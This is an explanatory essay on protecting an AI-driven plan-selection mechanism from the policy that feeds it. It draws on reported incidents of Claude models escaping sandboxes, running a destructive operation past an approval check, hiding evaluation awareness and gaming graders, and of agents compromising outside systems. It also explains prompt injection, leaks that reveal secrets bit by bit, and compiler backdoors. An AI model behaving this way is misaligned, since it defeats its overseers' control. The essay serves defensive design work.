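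Newer Claude models seem to do this much less. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.2 less likely to escape in controlled tests. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

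These rates come from a sandbox with known holes. When Mythos 5.1 worked in an outside partner's ordinary sandbox, it read files it shouldn't have had access to in one of thousands of trials. It didn't try to hide this, and Anthropic rated the incident low severity. Within Anthropic, monitoring found the model working around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. In one of those cases, a destructive operation got past a check that required the user's approval, which the user hadn't given. If the firm let a manager order a redraw, a check of that kind would be almost the only thing preventing a policy from getting an unauthorized one.

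Very large samples can make a rate look lower than it is. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases where its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, and only 9.2 million showed signs of internet access, so four in 481 million probably understates how often a model will break in when it can. An earlier, narrower search had also missed one of the four incidents.

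### From test code to a threshold and a draw

These studies tested models against scorers, test files, rules and sandboxes. None used a satisficing mechanism, so any conclusion about a threshold and a random draw rests on analogy.

The analogy is closest for the selection code, because a file that holds the threshold is much like a file that holds a test to a policy with access to the firm's servers. Models that interfere with one would probably interfere with the other. The analogy is weaker for the draw. *Towards Selection as Power* used scripted attacks, so it measured how vulnerable an external selection system was, not how often a model would choose to attack it.

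These studies are least informative about the easiest way for a policy to steer the mechanism, which is through the plans it chooses to propose. A policy that leaves 80 acceptable plans off its list doesn't open a forbidden file or run a suspicious command, so its rate of interference would be zero under the rule in *OWE-Bench*. The monitors that AISI and Anthropic used might also miss the omission, since they check for actions that break a rule.

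There are also reasons to expect less interference than in the tests. The policy only needs a plan that meets the threshold, and models cheat most on tasks they can barely do. If a tenth of all feasible plans pass, a capable policy can easily succeed without cheating, though this gets harder as the firm raises the threshold.

Most of the interference in these tests also seems to have served the task. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 used workarounds to finish what the user had asked for, not to pursue an independent goal. Its behavioural audit found that the model was slightly more willing than Claude Opus 5 to bypass approval checks, but slightly less inclined to probe the limits of its permissions for no reason. This supports the view that training rewards interference, but it provides little evidence about a policy with a long-term goal of its own, which might behave perfectly until it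 had a reason to interfere.

### Would the models behave the same outside a test?

UK AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. A low rate of interference in such tests could therefore mean that the model rarely interferes, or only that it rarely interferes when it suspects it is being tested.

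Suppose a model interferes 20% of the time when it thinks a situation is real and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects 96% of tests, it will interfere only in the other 4%, and its measured rate will be 20% of 4%, or 0.8%. Its real rate would be 25 times that. Nothing shows that Mythos 5.2 behaves this way, and a model can consider that it might be in a test without acting on the thought, but the test result alone can't rule this behavior out.

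cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses evidence that the thought does sometimes affect behaviour. Anthropic had an investigator model examine the internal workings of its models during simulated scenarios, and a judge model score how far awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice. The score was high enough to indicate such a link in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema's complaint is that Anthropic gives little indication of which way the choices changed, or by how much.

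A model can also behave worse when it suspects it is being tested. In the four incidents Anthropic investigated, the test developers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A model that believes its environment is simulated may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Some of the high rates in tests could therefore overstate how often the same model would interfere with its scoring code in a firm's data centre.

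Evaluators can't rely on a model to say when it suspects it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. The model before it identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

Awareness of a scorer may matter even more for an external mechanism than awareness of a test. At the start of its reinforcement learning, Mythos 5.1 reasoned in most of the longer coding episodes about how a grader would score its work, even though the instructions hadn't mentioned one. The rate didn't rise much during training, and Anthropic thinks this reasoning usually doesn't lead to gaming. Still, not telling a capable policy about a scorer probably won't keep it from guessing that one exists.

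### METR's review of Anthropic's evidence

METR, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour, has assessed how much confidence such evidence justifies. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It had raised this rating from "very low" by the time it released Mythos 5.1, because of the incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed several limitations, including the possibility that its models were aware of being evaluated more often than the company believed. Outside evaluators, rather than Anthropic's own alignment tests, had caught some of the recent problems.

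Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's view in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

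METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR's reasoning gives less reassurance about an external mechanism than its conclusion does. Starting a fire in a battery room takes far less capability than causing a global catastrophe, so a model too weak to cause a catastrophe may still be able to start the fire. METR also came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because of examples that appeared only in the internal report. An ordinary firm would probably monitor its models less than Anthropic does, and would be even less likely to notice a policy that interfered only occasionally.

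## How can the selection code be kept out of the policy's reach?

The firm can put the threshold, the random draw and the selection code on a separate machine that accepts proposals only as data. These parts are small enough for people to check thoroughly. The scorer is harder to protect because it has to read what the policy writes. A separate machine doesn't help if the policy, or a model like it, wrote the selection code.

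### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a standard design for this kind of problem for over 50 years. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, and worried that one of them might write a program to take over the machine. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended building such systems around a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it is allowed to do. The monitor has to meet three requirements:

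- **Always invoked.** No program can get around the check.
- **Tamper-proof.** No program can change the check.
- **Small enough to verify.** People can analyse and test all of it.

Anderson applied these requirements to GCOS III, a commercial operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but this check was off for most of the time the operating system worked on the user's behalf, so it wasn't always invoked. The whole operating system couldn't serve as the monitor either, because it had at least 200,000 instructions, far too many to verify. "Tiger teams" hired to break into such systems had succeeded every time. Anderson added that a failed attempt would have proved little, since the team might have missed a flaw.

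*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) applies the same principles to AI agents and assumes the model might attack the monitor itself. AI control researchers also design safeguards meant to hold even if the model tries to undermine them.

An external satisficing mechanism does fairly well on the three requirements, except at its two ends:

| Part | Always invoked? | Tamper-proof? | Small enough to verify? |
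|---|---|---|---|
| Scorer | Yes, if the selection code rejects unscored plans | Its code can be, but misleading text can still distort its scores | Yes for a short formula, no for a large learned model |
| Threshold | Yes | Yes, if the policy can't write to it | Yes, it is one comparison |
| Random draw | Yes | Yes, if the code freezes the list first and the policy can't affect the random number | Yes |
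| Selection code | Yes, if it is the only route from a proposal to an action | Yes, on a separate machine | Yes, if engineers keep it short |
| Execution step | Only if the policy has no other way to act | Only if the policy doesn't carry out the plan itself | Rarely |

The size of the selection code has to include everything it relies on, so a 200-line program isn't small if it runs on an operating system with millions of lines. One solution is to build the logic directly into a programmable chip. Sha suggests this for safety-critical controllers in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, because it makes them immune to faults in the operating system. The selection logic, a threshold and a draw, is simple enough to build this way.

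The first requirement is easy to break by accident. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an incident in which OpenAI was running agents in separate sandboxes without direct internet access. The agents could still reach a shared service for downloading software packages, and they used it to communicate with each other and send requests to the internet. They then compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and gained administrator access to an OpenAI research cluster. The electricity firm could make a similar mistake by isolating the selection code but leaving the policy with a login to the building's control system.

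### A scorer that nobody can verify

A learned scorer would fail the third requirement even if it were small. People can verify a program only against a precise statement of what it should do, and nobody has one for "recognize a harmful electricity plan". *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* makes the same objection to using a language model as a reference monitor.

Fixed rules are easier to verify and take less compute to run. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026), a system built around a fixed-rule gate cut the success rate of attacks from 98.3% to 7.7%, and the gate used no tokens. But a sandbox contributed much of that protection, and the system blocked 11.1% of legitimate actions. The rules could also cover only what someone could list in advance.

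Testing a learned scorer on one plan at a time can also give a misleading impression of safety. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, consider a gate that wrongly admits 5% of bad proposals. If its errors are independent, the chance that at least one bad proposal gets through is 40% when the policy submits ten and 92% when it submits 50. A policy that submitted 50 different harmful plans and nothing else would therefore usually get at least one past the scorer, and the draw would have only harmful plans to choose from. (If the scorer's errors all have the same cause, extra attempts help less.)

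Wan and colleagues prove that a different kind of gate avoids this problem. This gate first works out a set of allowed actions, rather than judging each proposal. The policy can then choose anything in the set, and the gate replaces any other choice with a safe fallback. The chance of carrying out a bad action is no higher than the chance that the set contains one, even if the policy is hostile and knows everything about the system.

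The firm could do this by listing allowed settings, such as a range of temperatures for each room, and accepting only plans within those limits. The policy must have no way around the gate, and its current proposals must not affect the set. Over many steps, the total risk is at most

(sum of the risks that each set contains a bad action) + (risk that the safety case for the fallback is wrong)

A 0.1% risk each month and a 0.5% risk for the fallback add up to 1.7% over a year. The random draw adds no protection against harms that the firm can rule out in this way, but it is still useful against harms that nobody thought to list.

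No gate can make up for missing information, though. Suppose a plan is safe if the batteries are new and dangerous if they are old, and the firm's sensors barely distinguish the two cases. If the sensor readings let any decision rule's approval rate differ by at most 10 percentage points between the two cases, Wan and colleagues' second theorem implies that a gate that allows the plan 80% of the time when it is safe must also allow it at least 70% of the time when it is dangerous.

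### What noninterference would require

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gave a stricter definition of keeping one part of a system out of another's reach, called noninterference. One part doesn't interfere with another if, in the words of the research institute SRI, nothing it does "can influence subsequent outputs seen by the other". If the system were run again with the same inputs, but without anything the first part did, the other part would see exactly the same outputs.

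Strict noninterference between the policy and the final choice would make the mechanism pointless, because the firm would get the same result whatever the policy proposed. The firm needs a weaker property. Write the result as

result = F(L, R)

where L is the list of proposals, R is the random number and F is the rule, including the scorer, the threshold and the selection code. The policy may change L, but it must not change F or R. In other words, proposals enter as data and can't change the rule applied to them.

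John Rushby's 1992 report *Noninterference, transitivity, and channel-control security policies* extends the theory to cases like this, where one part may influence another only through an approved channel. In a standard example, secret messages may affect what a network carries only after passing through an encryption device.

The weaker property still rules out some designs that look harmless. A threshold based on recent scores violates it, because last month's proposals change this month's F. A scorer that the firm retrains on the policy's own proposals also violates it, unless people independently check both the data and the new scorer before the firm uses it.

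The information that gets back to the policy must also be limited. The policy mustn't learn R before the list is final, which is why the firm might use a commitment scheme. Even a "passed" or "failed" gives the policy some information about the scorer, and if it can resubmit without limit, it can use the results to find the scorer's blind spots. Ten yes-or-no answers are enough to single out one of about 1,000 possibilities.

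*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a leak of this kind in CaMeL, a well-known security design for AI agents. CaMeL tracks secret information within each run, but a loop outside the tracked code restarts any run that fails a security check. Whether a run failed can reveal one bit of a secret, so an attacker who can trigger enough restarts can recover all of it. The firm could close the equivalent leak by accepting only one list of plans per decision and not telling the policy which plans passed.

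### When the proposal is a program

If the mechanism runs proposals as code, they could interfere with the selection. Suppose each electricity plan includes a program to control the cooling, and the scorer runs it in a simulation to estimate the savings. If the program and the scorer share a Python process, one line of the program can replace the scoring function with one that always returns 30%. The program may also be able to lower the threshold or change the other plans' scores. This is a realistic risk, because current models sometimes tamper with the code that scores them.

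Anderson drew a similar distinction between users. The technology of 1972 could contain people who could only send queries to a database, provided that nobody had hidden a trap door in the system, but it couldn't contain people who could run their own programs.

The firm should therefore run each program on a separate, disposable machine that has no network connection and no copy of the scorer. The simulator should run outside that machine, sending temperatures to the program and receiving cooling settings back. The scorer can then calculate electricity use from the simulator's records instead of using the program's own figure. The firm should also wipe the machine after each test so that one program can't leave anything behind for the next.

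Plain text can also act as a program if the scorer is a language model. A plan might contain an instruction to award it full marks and ignore the other proposals. Security researchers call this prompt injection, and it is hard to prevent because a language model receives its instructions and its data as a single stream of text.

### Separating data from control flow

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with prompt injection by splitting an agent into parts. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

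1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but no untrusted data, and writes a program for carrying out the request.
2. A separate interpreter runs the program.
3. When the program needs something from an untrusted document, a quarantined model reads the document and returns a value. This model can't use any tools.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from and checks it against security rules before passing it to a tool.

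An instruction hidden in a document can therefore change a value, but it can't add a step to the program.

This design is easy to apply to the selection code because the code's steps are the same every time. Engineers can write the program themselves and leave out the privileged model. A quarantined model could read one proposal at a time, with no memory of the others, and return the estimated savings. A misleading proposal could still inflate its own estimate, but it couldn't lower another proposal's estimate or change the threshold.

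The main drawback of this separation is that general-purpose agents fail at many more tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a test in which none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 ordinary tasks, compared with 59 for the paper's own system. Garby and colleagues report that turning on CaMeL's security rules halves the number of tasks it completes. In *SPA* (2026), similar checks stopped all the attacks in 949 runs but cut the completion rate from 53% to 29%, mostly because they blocked untrusted data from sensitive tools.

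Separation also uses more computing power. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed about 2.8 times as many tokens as an undefended agent for a typical task. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL for agents that operate a computer through its screen. This version used 1.88 times as many tokens and kept up to 57% of the performance of the strongest models. These agents have to plan for screens they haven't seen yet, so their programs averaged about 40 branches. The selection code would probably lose much less performance, since its steps are fixed in advance.

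Most of these tests involve an honest model and a hostile outsider, whereas the firm is worried about a hostile policy. *Bounded Agents* (2026) comes closer by simulating a fully compromised model, inserting the attacker's action after the model's first legitimate one. Its defence prevented every attempt to steal data but lowered the task completion rate by 8.6 percentage points. The result is encouraging, but a scripted attack doesn't adapt to the defence as a capable policy might.

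Separation also leaves the data untrustworthy. Foerster and colleagues showed that an attacker can deceive the model that reads the screen and so choose which of the program's existing branches runs. In one attack, an advertisement disguised as a cookie notice got the agent to click through to a malicious website. A misleading electricity plan works the same way, because "Accept this plan" is already a branch of the selection code and the policy only has to get the scorer to return a high enough number.

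Another weakness appears when one agent passes work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and hid an instruction in a database. The first two agents safely handled the instruction as data, but the second put it into a message to the third, which treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed private information to the attacker.

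The firm could easily make this mistake after the draw. The selection code may treat the winning plan purely as data, but if it hands the text to another AI agent with the instruction "carry this out", everything in the plan becomes an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues solve this by sending trusted instructions and untrusted values through separate channels. In their tests, 0.0% of attacks succeeded with this method, compared with 0.2% when agents were protected separately and 12.9% with no protection. For the electricity plans, engineers could write the instruction once and let the winning plan supply only the temperatures and equipment settings.

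### A simple controller that can overrule a complex one

Even a plan that consists only of settings can be harmful, so the execution step needs its own safeguard. A well-tested one from engineering is the Simplex architecture, which lets a complex controller run a system until the system gets close to danger, then switches to a simple, verified controller.

Sha explains the principle with sorting. Suppose engineers have a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they can't verify. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or change any item. A short verified program then checks that the result is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list instead, so the output is always correct even if the fast program is faulty.

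A command to an aircraft is harder to check, because people may not know whether it is the best one. But the system can check whether the command would leave the aircraft in a state from which the simple controller could still recover. The Boeing 777 has a sophisticated main controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the 747, which had been in use for over 25 years. The main controller is supposed to keep the aircraft within the limits that the secondary one can handle.

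In the data centre, a simple controller could monitor the temperature of the battery room and turn the cooling back on if it got too high, whichever plan had been selected. The controller wouldn't need to understand the plan, but it would have to act early enough. If the batteries become dangerous at 45°C, the room can warm by 1°C a minute, and the cooling takes ten minutes to work, then the controller has to turn the cooling on by 35°C.

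This works only if the complex part can't corrupt the simple one, which Sha lists as a condition. A policy that could reprogram the thermostat or falsify its readings could defeat the safeguard. The simple controller also protects only against dangers it can measure, so it would prevent the fire but wouldn't detect that every winning plan used the same supplier.

*GURU* (2026) extends the Simplex idea to a hierarchy of AI agents, with validated software as the fallback and a rules engine deciding between them. It also cites experience from nuclear power plants, where the main worry about digital controls is a software fault that affects every identical copy at once. The usual defence is to use different designs, which gets harder if the same AI model wrote all of them.

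### When a model writes the code that constrains it

A policy that can't access the selection code while running may still have helped write that code. Claude writes 90% of Anthropic's code, according to Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026), and Anthropic's own figure for code contributions in September 2026 was over 90%. Before early 2025, Claude's share of the code going into Anthropic's products was in the low single digits (The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*). Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*, reported that about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering work at the company as of August.

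These figures show that a firm could easily end up with selection code written by the model that the code is meant to constrain, perhaps because someone asked an agent to fix a minor bug. They don't suggest that Claude sabotages code. A small change could be enough to weaken the constraint, such as a draw that slightly favours plans near the top of the list. The change would look like an ordinary programming mistake, and it might be a real one.

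The simplest precaution is for people to write the selection code by hand and approve every change. People can do this for a few hundred lines, though not for everything that 30,000 agents produce. But the code still depends on other software, including the compiler that translates it into machine instructions.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, showed in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* why reading the code isn't enough. The attack has three steps:

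1. Change the compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the program that checks logins.
2. Change it again so that whenever it compiles a new copy of the compiler, it adds both changes to the copy.
3. Compile this version once, then delete both changes from the compiler's source code.

The source code of both the login program and the compiler is now clean, but the working compiler still adds the secret password, and so does every compiler built with it. A compromised compiler could bias the firm's random draw in the same way, even though the engineers wrote every line of the selection code themselves. (A model's traits can similarly pass to another model through training data that looks harmless.) Anderson had anticipated part of the problem in 1972 and recommended that compilers for secure systems be certified free of trap doors or have their output checked independently.

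David A. Wheeler developed a way to detect Thompson's attack, called diverse double-compiling. Suppose the firm suspects a compiler A and has its source code. In the simplest case, where A was built by compiling that source with A itself, the test works like this:

1. Compile A's source with an unrelated compiler, T. The result, B, should behave as the source specifies, although its machine code will differ from A's because T translates things differently.
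2. Compile A's source again, this time with B. Call the result C.
3. Compare C with A, bit by bit.

If A matches its source, A and B translate that source in the same way, so C should be identical to A. If A contains a hidden change that isn't in the source, C won't contain it and the two will differ. The test works only if compilation gives the same output every time and T doesn't contain the same hidden change. T can be slow and outdated, so the firm could use a compiler from before AI models could write much code. Someone still has to read A's source, because the test shows only that A matches it.

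Formal verification goes further by proving that a program meets a written specification for every possible input. Garby and colleagues used Lean, a system for computer-checked proofs, to verify the program that calls the model and runs its agents. They proved a form of noninterference that covers even agents that generate and run their own code. They believe it is the first such program with machine-checked security theorems. An agent they built on it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

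A useful feature of formal proofs is that the firm doesn't have to trust whoever wrote them. An AI could write both the selection code and the proof, and a small, independent proof checker would reject any invalid step. People would then need to check the specification, which is much shorter. For the selection code, it might require that:

- the winning plan is on the frozen list and reaches the threshold;
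- every distinct passing plan has the same chance of winning;
- the code returns "no plan" if nothing passes;
- no proposal can change the threshold, the code or the random number.

Without the second requirement, code that always picked the first passing plan would meet the specification, and the policy could choose the winner by listing it first. The proof takes the scores as given, so it can't show that the scorer recognizes harmful plans.

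Finally, the firm has to make sure the version it verified is the one that runs. Some computers have hardware that checks software before loading it and refuses anything without the right digital signature. Engineers could sign the verified selection code and keep the signing key offline, so that an AI agent could suggest changes to the code but not install them.
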